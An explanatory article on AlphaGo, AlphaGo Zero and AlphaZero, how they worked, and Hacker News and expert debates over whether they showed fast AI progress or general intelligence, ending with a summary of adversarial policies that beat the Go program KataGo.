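# The Hacker News debate over AlphaGo and DeepMind's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol

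## What did AlphaGo and its successors do, and where did Hacker News discuss them?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014, built it. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Programmers followed the match on Hacker News, a technology forum owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator. They argued there about whether AI was moving faster than expected, whether a program that played Go well was any step towards general intelligence, and how to judge DeepMind and Google. The argument resumed in late 2017, when DeepMind published two successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Much of it depends on exactly what these programs did and how they did it.

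### Why Go was hard for computers

Go has two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones captures them and takes them off the board. The aim is to finish with more territory than the opponent. White moves second and gets points in compensation (7.5 in the match with Lee). The game involves no chance, and both players see everything relevant to the position, which makes Go, like chess, a game of perfect information. In principle, a computer could find the best move by following every line of play to its end.

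In practice, no program can search every possible game of Go or chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a chess player about 35, and the difference compounds with every turn. With 250 choices at each turn, a Go game of 150 moves could be played in roughly 10^360 ways. *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, in Scientific American, gives the same figure, compared with 10^120 possible games for chess and 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

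Go is hard for computers partly because of its size, but also because unfinished games are hard to score. Chess is also far too large to search to the end, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs look some moves ahead and score the position they reach, and even a simple count of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. Go has no such simple measure, because every stone is worth the same and whether a group of stones is strong or already lost may depend on fighting that has not started yet. Human players judge positions by shape, using ideas such as "light" and "heavy" groups and *aji*, the possibilities latent in a position. Programmers found these ideas much harder to write down than the rules.

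Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations and favouring those that have turned out well. To judge a position, these programs played it out to the end many times with fast, more or less random moves and counted the wins. They reached amateur strength this way.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which DeepMind trained in three stages. The first, the policy network, proposes likely good moves in a position. It learned from 30 million positions in 160,000 recorded games, with each position paired with the move the human player made. It then predicted the human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%, according to *AlphaGo*, the 2016 announcement by David Silver, the project's lead researcher, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder.

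A network that only imitates people is unlikely to beat the best of them, so in the second stage the policy network played against itself and adjusted its choices according to whether it won. This is reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error, guided by a reward. The resulting network could defeat the strongest existing Go programs by playing the move it rated highest, without looking ahead.

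The third stage produced the value network, which estimates who will win from a position. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, this time from self-play games. Specialists found this part the most striking. On the day of the announcement, a contributor to the Computer-go mailing list thread *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) wrote that the value network did what the field had "failed at for over 20 years" and had used Monte Carlo search to avoid.

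On each turn, AlphaGo simulated many continuations from the current position. The policy network limited the search to a small range of plausible moves. At each new position, the program combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It used the combined score to update its evaluation of the moves leading there, so that later simulations favoured the moves that were doing well. It then played the move that had done best. Because the policy network reduced the breadth of the search and the value network reduced its depth, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its games than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

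The drawback was that nobody could follow AlphaGo's reasoning. A Hacker News user called clickok made this point after the first game against Lee, in *Hacker News Comments on Match 1*. Clickok was familiar with reinforcement learning but could follow only the tactics of the game, not the larger strategy. Clickok could imagine doing a primitive version of Deep Blue's search by hand, using its rules for scoring a position, but thought that working through AlphaGo's value network with pen and paper, even a few times, would probably take longer than the match allowed.

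AlphaGo also maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a move with a 90% chance of winning by two stones over one with an 85% chance of winning by fifty. Cade Metz reported, in an article excerpted in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (2016), that this explains some moves in Seoul that the commentators thought slack, since AlphaGo did not need to extend its lead when it was comfortably ahead.

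### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other programs, and running on a single machine it won 499 of 500 games. From 5 to 9 October 2015, it played Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, in private in London and won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional before, and experts had thought a win against the elite was at least ten years away. DeepMind kept the result secret until the journal *Nature* published its paper in January 2016.

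Fan was a professional of the second rank (2-dan) and, according to Scientific American, outside the world's top 300. Lee had won 18 international titles. After studying AlphaGo's games against Fan, Lee expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 on a bad day, but the program he played in Seoul was much stronger than the version that had played Fan. Each side had two hours plus three one-minute periods of overtime, and the prize was a million dollars. All five games ended in resignation.

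AlphaGo won the first game, on 9 March, after a close and violent fight that Lee provoked. The second game, on 10 March, contained the most famous move of the match, AlphaGo's 37th. The program left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, placing a black stone just beneath a lone white one, where no professional expected it. The commentators could not tell whether the move was good, and Lee took nearly 15 minutes to respond. AlphaGo won that game too, and its third win, on 12 March, decided the match.

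Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March. AlphaGo had held a strong position until Lee's 78th move, which commentators called brilliant. Hassabis (2016) recorded in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a running log of the match, that the program made a mistake on its next move and never recovered. On 15 March AlphaGo won the last game after 280 moves, despite an early move that looked like another blunder.

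AlphaGo's style struck people who knew Go even before move 37. A Hacker News user called fhe, who had learned the game as a teenager in China, posted a long comment on the news of the first win, and Ethan Chiel quoted it in Splinter's *Here's what's exciting about Google's AI beating a human Go champion*. fhe explained that Go teachers train pupils to treat connected stones as one unit, like an army, that is strong or weak, alive or dead, because no one can think about a hundred stones separately. AlphaGo's moves sometimes made no sense in those terms, so fhe suggested that it might group stones differently or not at all. To fhe this was like "another intelligent species opening up a new way of looking at the world", though fhe added that this world was a very specific one. The comment is an outside guess by an amateur who had studied AI at college, and Chiel warned readers to treat it as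 one.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* as a single network that takes the stones on the board and the recent history of the position, and returns a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v* for the player's chance of winning. It doesn't use the quick playouts or hand-made input features of earlier versions.

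Training starts from random play and uses search inside the training loop. In each position the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far in the search beneath that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries promising moves early, but a move's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

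The search returns a set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it visited each move. These are usually better than the network's first instincts, because they come from looking ahead. The program plays on in this way until the game ends with a winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1. It then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. Each improvement to the network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches produce better training data for the network.

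After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while the older version used 48. A second, larger network trained for 40 days. The table gives the Elo ratings that Silver and colleagues calculated for each version, with five seconds of thinking time per move. Elo measures playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score. With a 200-point gap, the stronger side should win about three games in four.

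| Version | Learned from | Chips used in play | Elo | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games and features, with Zero's algorithm | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 |
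| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's post for general readers, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's improvement to no longer being held back by the limits of human knowledge. There is good evidence for part of that. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games, and although it was better at predicting professionals' moves, the self-taught player was beating it within a day. But the ratings suggest that the engineering mattered more. AlphaGo Master, which still used human data, was rated about 1,100 points above the version that beat Lee, while AlphaGo Zero was only some 330 points above Master. Tests of the network design also support this. A more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

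AlphaZero followed on 5 December 2017. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that a Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, which is not true of chess. It was also designed on the assumption that every game has a winner, whereas AlphaZero estimates an expected outcome and so allows for draws. With those changes, nearly the same settings worked for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind still trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games.

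AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72, though critics soon disputed whether the conditions were fair. It played white in 25 of its wins. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied far more on how it judged positions than on how many it searched.

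### The Hacker News threads

Anyone with an account on Hacker News can post a link or a question. Other users upvote it, and the front page ranks posts by votes and freshness, so most discussions are over within a day or two. A post and its comments make up a thread. Replies appear beneath the comments they answer, and votes help decide which comments readers see first, although only a comment's author can see its score. Most users write under pseudonyms. Programmers and people in or around start-ups set the tone, and some users are academics and researchers. Readers have to take users' claims about their own expertise on trust.

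AlphaGo was one of many subjects on Hacker News. Hacker Newsletter, an independent weekly digest of popular threads, listed "AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol again in match 2 of 5" in *Issue #291* (2016), alongside items on Microsoft's database software and a proposal to ban homework in elementary schools. It listed "AlphaGo Zero: Learning from scratch" in *Issue #374* (2017), dated 20 October, and the AlphaZero paper in *Issue #380* (2017), dated 8 December. The digests give titles and links but not the comments.

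This account relies on three main copies or quotations made elsewhere, not on the forum's own pages, for what people wrote in March 2016. *Hacker News Comments on Match 1* collects remarks on the video of the first game by clickok, dzdt, pschanely and a few others. A blog post of 9 March, *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol* (2016; spelling as in the original), reproduces four points that clickok made in a thread on the same game. The third source is Chiel's long quotation from fhe. No copy of a thread from January 2016 has been found, so this account lacks the forum's first reaction to Fan Hui's defeat.

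It is not certain who pointed out that the match commentators had begun to call AlphaGo "he" instead of "it". In the collection of copied comments on the first game, the names taneq and tvvocold run together above the comment, which is probably taneq's.

A handful of users wrote these comments, most within a day or so of a startling result, and two of the three sources contain only what a blogger or a journalist thought worth repeating, so the comments are not a representative sample of opinion on Hacker News. The blogger called clickok's comments "great", and Chiel found fhe's "very interesting". Users who were indifferent, or who read the thread without commenting, were much less likely to be quoted, so the record from that week probably makes the forum look more impressed than it was.

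## Did the win show that AI was progressing faster than expected?

After the first game in Seoul, clickok wrote on Hacker News that AlphaGo's improvement since October was "kinda shocking". In a few months the program had gone from the level of a middling professional to the level of the world's best. Clickok concluded that progress is fairly rapid once researchers find an approach that works, and told readers to expect "more of the same, more often" in the coming years. Clickok pointed mainly to trends across machine learning. More people were entering the field, the algorithms were improving, and the makers of graphics chips (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for neural networks, had begun to treat machine learning as a market of its own. Clickok expected larger networks and datasets to follow.

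### How much AlphaGo improved in five months

Pinouchon, the blogger who copied out these remarks in *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol*, agreed that the jump was hard to believe and put it at about 500 to 600 Elo points. The Elo formula turns that into something more tangible. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Draws are very rare in Go under modern rules, so E is effectively the chance of winning. With D = 500, the power of ten is about 0.056 and E is about 0.947. With D = 600, they are about 0.032 and 0.969. On Pinouchon's estimate, the March program would have beaten the October one in roughly 95 to 97 games out of 100.

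The estimate was good. DeepMind's 2017 ratings put the versions that played Fan Hui and Lee 595 points apart, although those ratings come from fast games on different chips and are only a rough guide to strength under match conditions.

Clickok was also right not to rate the October version too highly. It beat Fan 5–0 in the formal games, but Fan won two of the five informal games they also played, which allowed less time per move. Eight wins in ten games correspond to a lead of about 240 points, although ten games are too few to estimate the lead reliably.

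### Where the ten-year forecast came from

AlphaGo's large gain in five months does not by itself show that progress was faster than expected. Press reports in January 2016 said that AlphaGo had arrived a decade early, and the best-known source for that estimate is Rémi Coulom, the French programmer who devised Monte Carlo tree search for his program Crazy Stone. In early 2014, Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda after starting with four extra stones. A reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without the head start, and he said maybe ten years, adding that he did not like to make predictions.

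Coulom offered no calculation to support his forecast. He was speaking after a year in which Go programs had made little progress, and some Go players doubted that computers would ever catch up. Later accounts left out his caution. Big Think, summarising the article that quoted him, said that "experts" put computer dominance at least ten years away. DeepMind also cited experts and a ten-year figure when it unveiled AlphaGo, and Hassabis noted that until then computers had played Go only as well as amateurs.

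Others had made shorter forecasts. Miles Brundage, a researcher who studies such predictions, collected some of them before the Seoul match in "AlphaGo and AI Progress", a blog essay dated 28 February 2016, though he wrote that he knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by one year. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, posted on the same blog, Brundage (2018) found that his own predictions had done slightly better than chance.

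The boldest early forecast came from Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that a machine could reach world-champion strength within ten years. He estimated that newer technology would make a single chip a hundred times as fast as all of Deep Blue, that combining 480 of those chips would multiply the speed by another hundred, and that ten more years of progress in chipmaking would multiply it by a hundred again. The resulting machine would examine more than 100 trillion positions a second. Hsu also proposed reducing the search by abandoning clearly inferior lines and storing the results of local fights for reuse.

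AlphaGo beat Lee nine years later, while examining thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Because Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method, his prediction is weak evidence that anyone understood in 2007 how a computer would beat a top Go player, though it does show that an informed person could expect it to happen by 2017. The user nl posted the article to Hacker News on 20 March 2016, five days after the match ended, and it received 20 comments.

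### The case against surprise

Alex Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo tree search, wrote the day after DeepMind's announcement that he found AlphaGo very impressive but not surprising. He pointed to earlier research. In December 2014 DeepMind had released a paper on a neural network that learned to predict experts' moves. The network chose a move in a few milliseconds without any search, while other programs searched for about five seconds. It did not beat the best of those programs, but a short section at the end of the paper described an attempt to combine it with tree search. Irpan thought that from then on the remaining task was clearly to combine the two without letting the computing time become unmanageable. Two other researchers had released a similar network ten days earlier, and a group at Facebook was working on the same problem. Coulom had made his guess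 before any of this work appeared.

The value network also had precursors. After the news of AlphaGo, a contributor to the Computer-go mailing list pointed out that another member had reported trying to train a network on win rates the previous February. Even clickok, though shocked, remembered a 2009 thesis that mentioned David Silver's use of reinforcement learning in Go, and marvelled that seven years separated those trials from the win over Lee.

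Irpan's case is stronger for AlphaGo's design than for its results. He had expected the gains to come from search, and the paper surprised him. Without any search, the policy network trained by self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier networks trained only on human games had won 11%. Someone who had read everything published by 2014 could have guessed AlphaGo's components and still underestimated how well it would play. On the mailing list, the games researcher Simon Lucas said he could not think of another mature, hard-fought problem in AI where a new system had improved so much on the existing ones.

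Brundage thought part of this improvement came from DeepMind's spending. In the company's tests, AlphaGo's rating ranged from around 2,200 to well over 3,000 depending only on the hardware. Extra machines alone added more to its rating than AlphaGo's entire gain between October and March. By the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point advantage is expected to win 99 games in 100. The smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, far more computing power than any earlier Go program had reported. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, compared with one or two at Facebook.

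Brundage added that DeepMind's comparison left out the newest competitors. Facebook's program had risen two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen had also improved, reportedly by adding neural networks. He concluded that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the trend, but that a forecaster should have allowed for a serious attempt by a rich company.

This is a good argument about the match with Fan, the only one Brundage had as evidence, but it explains less of what came afterwards. AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against professionals around the turn of 2017, was rated far above the version that beat Lee, even though it played on a twelfth as many chips. Hardware used during play cannot explain that improvement, although hardware used in training may explain some of it.

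Another of Brundage's observations has held up better. If more hardware alone can take a program from amateur to professional strength, the whole range of human skill at Go is narrow compared with the range open to computers. A program that improves steadily will cross the human range quickly, and its progress will look like a sudden leap. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had begun ten or twenty years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. Clickok's shock at the five months is compatible with this, because the gap between a middling professional and Lee Sedol is enormous to a Go player but was smaller than the improvement DeepMind could get by adding computers.

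### Yudkowsky's warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, drew a far more alarming conclusion. On the day of the January announcement, he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before very powerful AI. He did not consider Deep Blue's win over Kasparov or robotic cars to be such signs.

Yudkowsky's point was about how hard it would be to build such AI, and he did not think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would necessarily be the method that led to it. People can play Go well by intuition because the human brain's learning machinery works on many kinds of task. If artificial networks could now do something similar in Go, and a single design could also learn many old computer games, then perhaps human intelligence was not so complicated and researchers had already found some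 of its basic principles. He also took the result as evidence against the view that AI always improves smoothly.

Part of this argument depends on Yudkowsky's shaky claim that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, but the one actual extrapolation that Brundage cites was off by a year. If the ten-year figure was mostly Coulom's guess, AlphaGo is much weaker evidence that progress departed from the trend. The argument from intuition would hold equally well if everyone had expected the win, but it assumes that skill at Go indicates something about skill at other tasks, which is a separate dispute.

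Yudkowsky had not foreseen AlphaGo either, and later wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. After the second game in Seoul, he suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that superhuman play might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. Days later, he added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the post.

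Irpan watched the same five games and gave a 75% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual tasks people can, would arrive in 20 to 40 years. After arguing with friends, he changed his estimate to a 50% chance that it would arrive in 30 to 55 years. One match could support either view, depending on how much each man thought Go had in common with other intellectual tasks.

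None of the Hacker News comments copied from that week addresses these arguments directly. Those in *Hacker News Comments on Match 1* are mostly about the broadcast and the difficulty of following the play. The user pschanely asked whether this was the most important contest between human and computer "of our lifetimes" and thought it should be a bigger deal. Another user, clickok, came closest to the experts' dispute by remarking that AlphaGo came from a company at the forefront of both research and hardware. Clickok saw the growth of such resources as a reason to expect more surprises, which is compatible with Brundage's view that DeepMind's resources were a reason to be less surprised.

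### Training without human games

In February 2016 Brundage had said that he would be more impressed by a version of AlphaGo trained on self-play alone. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and without such a version no one could tell how much of its strength came from them. DeepMind settled the question in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, and the speed of its learning startled people who had been following closely. One contributor to an online discussion of the paper had reasoned that if learning from human games took about a month, learning from nothing would take between three months and several years. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. The contributor now guessed that the human games had provided perhaps a day's head start.

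That was a real surprise, and it is better documented than the ten-year estimate because the guess came with its reasoning. But it concerned a single game with fixed rules, which a computer can play against itself millions of times.

The Atari scores that Brundage tracked are one test of clickok's prediction, which was about AI in general. Researchers had programs learn about fifty old video games and scored them on a scale where 100% matched a professional games tester. At the start of 2017, the best median score was about 150%. Brundage extended the trend by eye and gave an 80% chance that the score would reach between 300% and 500% by the end of the year. It reached 434%, but the program responsible used a great deal of computing power. The best result on resources like those of 2016 was 223%. Scores rose on both measures, and the larger gain came partly from the growth in hardware that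 clickok had pointed to.

Brundage marked some forecasts on the same list as wrong, including a 70% chance of superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, and a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved. He found that he did best where he could extend a numerical trend and worst where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a feeling that a subject was "hot". Forecasting "more of the same" for 2017 was sound as long as it meant progress on the same kind of task.

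### From Go to driving

Eight years after the match, Hacker News users were still arguing about what it implied for other technologies. Lee had expected an easy win based on AlphaGo's games against Fan, and in a March 2024 thread ArtTimeInvestor extrapolated from that misjudgement to self-driving cars. Users svachalek and Buttons840 objected that nobody knows where progress will level off.

The objection is sound. Lee mistakenly assumed that AlphaGo would be as strong in March as it had been in October. Avoiding that mistake requires allowing for improvement, not assuming that improvement never stops. Go programs did keep improving for a long time, and the strongest AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,400 points above the program that beat Lee. Nobody could have predicted that from the games in Seoul, and it does not show how far self-driving cars will improve, since a car cannot practise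 by crashing millions of times.

Self-driving technology has progressed far enough to provide a usable service. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by the end of 2025 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars drive only in areas that the company has chosen and mapped. This refutes anyone who thought in 2024 that driverless cars would never work. But ArtTimeInvestor's opponents had claimed only that nobody knew how far the technology could progress, and it is still unknown whether it can produce a car that drives anywhere a person can.

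## Was AlphaGo a step towards general intelligence or a narrow game player?

Deep Blue, which only played chess, is the standard example of narrow AI, a system that is good at only one kind of task. Hacker News users compared AlphaGo with it from the first game in Seoul. In *Hacker News Comments on Match 1*, one user, probably taneq, wrote that they had always read that Deep Blue played mechanically, quite unlike a grandmaster, whereas AlphaGo seemed to play "very much like a human player".

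*Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol* reproduces remarks by clickok, who argued that anyone can write a program in a weekend that easily beats people at chess, and that writing it may give some intuition for how it "thinks". Clickok doubted that anyone could get the same insight into AlphaGo, whose value network was too large to work through by hand.

Feng-Hsiung Hsu, who led the Deep Blue team, said in a 2005 interview quoted by Splinter that speed had not been enough and that "you need to put the chess knowledge in". People wrote that knowledge as readable rules for scoring a position. AlphaGo's knowledge instead consisted of numbers that its networks had adjusted during training. Its learning methods were not specific to Go, but the trained program was. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, even changing the points White receives for moving second would have meant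 retraining every network.

The same notes suggest why AlphaGo could look human. The policy network trained only to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. The version that beat Fan Hui therefore began its search with moves a person might play, which explains a human style more simply than human-like thought does.

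### What fhe meant by chunking

fhe's guess that AlphaGo did not group stones as people do was about chunking, which means treating many items as one unit. Most people remember a telephone number as a few groups of digits, for example. Where a beginner at Go sees twelve black stones, a trained player sees one group and asks whether it is alive and how far its influence reaches.

fhe noticed that many of these ideas, such as thinking of a group as an army, come from the physical world. AlphaGo had no experience of that world, so it had no obvious reason to divide up the board in the same way.

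AlphaGo was given some help with groups. Its inputs included the number of stones a move would capture, which depends on which stones are connected, so it did not have to discover for itself that connected stones live and die together. fhe could not have told from the moves whether its networks also formed something like the concept of a "weak group", because that depends on their internal workings. Better evidence came years later, when researchers found a kind of group that strong Go programs consistently misjudge.

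### Mathematics as a game

In December 2017, after AlphaZero appeared, Hacker News users discussed whether people could learn the way it does. infinity0 objected that the method needs perfect information and a defined way to win. abecedarius replied that mathematics nearly qualifies, and seanwilson brought up machine-checkable proofs.

Machine-checked proof has a defined way to win. In Lean, a language for writing such proofs, the user states a theorem, which the system treats as a goal. Each step, called a tactic, either settles a goal or replaces it with others, and the proof is correct when no goals remain. Everything relevant is visible, as in Go. The main difference is that a Go player chooses among about 250 moves, while a tactic can be almost any piece of text.

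DeepMind applied AlphaZero's methods to theorem proving with AlphaProof, which couples a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm (Google DeepMind, 2024). AlphaProof needed a supply of problems to practise on, whereas a Go program can start every game from the same empty board. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of DeepMind's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof eventually practised on some 80 million formal statements. For a hard problem, it could also generate variants and train on them before trying again. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

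*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes another system with much of AlphaZero's machinery. A single network proposes tactics and estimates whether a goal is provable, and a Monte Carlo search uses both, with a formula related to AlphaGo Zero's Q + U. One successful tactic is enough to settle a goal, but a tactic may leave several new goals, all of which the program must prove. Aristotle therefore picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest goal it leaves, much as a chess player picks a move and then expects the opponent's best reply. It solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025.

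abecedarius and seanwilson were right that mathematics was open to this approach. It is harder to say how much of the later success belongs to AlphaZero. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture, but AlphaProof and Aristotle both start from a language model that has learned from human writing, which AlphaZero had no equivalent of. Other provers rely on different methods. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists Seed-Prover 1.5, a language model that ByteDance trained to call software tools, which solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students.

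The best comparison comes from DeepMind. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an elaborate agent on 353 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent kept a shared pool of draft proofs, ranked them by Elo rating and could use AlphaProof to fill gaps. It solved nine problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars each.

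Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a much simpler agent on those nine problems. Gemini wrote a proof, Lean reported the errors and Gemini tried again. This loop also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest, so AlphaZero's tree search was unnecessary for these proofs. The team compared the agents only on problems that the elaborate one had already solved, so the test does not show which would do better across all 353. Like AlphaZero, the simple loop meets the condition infinity0 named, a defined way to win. It may have more in common with AlphaZero, since Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models use some of AlphaGo's and AlphaZero's techniques, but he does not say which.

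infinity0's condition still causes trouble, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid and not whether the theorem is the one that mathematicians had in mind. For two of the Erdős problems, the agent found proofs that depended on an unintended reading of the word "density". The team corrected the statements, and the agent then proved the corrected versions.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematical results, including a proof of Barnette's conjecture in graph theory. Jake Boggan, a Hacker News user who had worked on the conjecture on and off for 24 years, wrote in a comment that the news was saddening "in a far-off way". The programmer Simon Willison reposted the comment under the tag "deep-blue" (Willison, 2026).

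### How many games a learner needs

A person learns Go from far fewer games than AlphaZero did. The user eutropia compared AlphaZero's 44 million training games with the 10,000 to 100,000 that a professional might play. The ratio is

44,000,000 / 100,000 = 440 at the low end, and 44,000,000 / 10,000 = 4,400 at the high end.

DeepMind reported that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go. By this measure, it had poor sample efficiency, meaning it improved little per game.

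pixl97 replied that elapsed time matters more. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours, or about 1,360 games a second across thousands of chips. A person who played one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play as many.

Each of them is right about a different kind of task. The number of attempts doesn't matter when a computer can simulate the task exactly and with little computation, but 44 million attempts are impossible when each one involves a patient or a customer, however fast the computer is. Comparing the number of games also slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because a professional also learns from teachers, books and other people's games, and comes to Go with the ideas about armies and territory that fhe described.

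Sample efficiency has improved since 2017. KataGo, a free Go program that trains much as AlphaZero did, needs far less data and computing than earlier programs of its type. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes some of the reasons. KataGo's network learns to predict which player will own each point of the board as well as who will win, so it learns much more from each game than it would from the result alone. But part of the gain in efficiency came from hand-made inputs about Go tactics, of the kind that AlphaGo Zero had discarded, and these make KataGo less general.

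### Langford's case

John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, objected in *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* to press reports that true AI now needed no further breakthroughs. He wrote that specialists had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search was unusually effective in Go, and that it was unclear whether AlphaGo's method would extend to board games where that search worked less well.

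Langford's deeper objection concerned exploration. DeepMind's programs for old Atari games did badly on about a quarter of them, and Langford suspected this was because they explored only locally, usually taking the action that looked best and occasionally a random one. Suppose a game gives its only reward after 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. A program choosing at random will succeed about once in a million (2^20) attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. If each wrong choice ends the game, a program that remembers what it has tried needs at most 21 attempts, because every failure rules out one option.

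Researchers had known of such systematic strategies since the 1990s, but these relied on a table of every situation the learner might meet. Nobody had a practical way to combine them with methods like neural networks, which have to generalise to new situations. Langford thought this was only one of several large gaps between AlphaGo and real AI, and feared that exaggerated promises would end in disappointment.

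AlphaZero resolved the doubt about other board games within two years, but the doubt about exploration lasted longer. At the end of 2017, programs were still failing at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, and those that later mastered it used methods designed for exploration. AlphaGo did not face this problem because every game of Go ends with a winner, even when both players move at random.

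kibwen made a similar point on Hacker News, arguing that Go is among the easier games. That sounds odd for a game that resisted computers for decades, but it is a fair description of what Go asks of a learning program. Nothing is hidden or left to chance, no moving objects put the player under time pressure, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly.

*Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, an essay on Scientific American's former blog network, went further and argued that special-purpose machines will win at any task with a precisely stated goal because they can drop every ability the task does not need. On this view, AlphaGo won because it was narrow. AlphaZero counts against this argument, since it was more general than AlphaGo Zero and still beat a version of it. The Erdős results count against it more strongly, since a general language model with a proof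 checker kept up with a system that included a specialised prover.

### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a Go program could be far stronger than any human and still lose to a very weak player. They trained an opponent for KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. The opponent repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo, whereas in ordinary self-play a program learns to beat one like itself. The opponent used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and learned only from its own turns.

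The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The team blocked this tactic and trained a second attacker, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captured all of it. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a level of search well beyond the best human players, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

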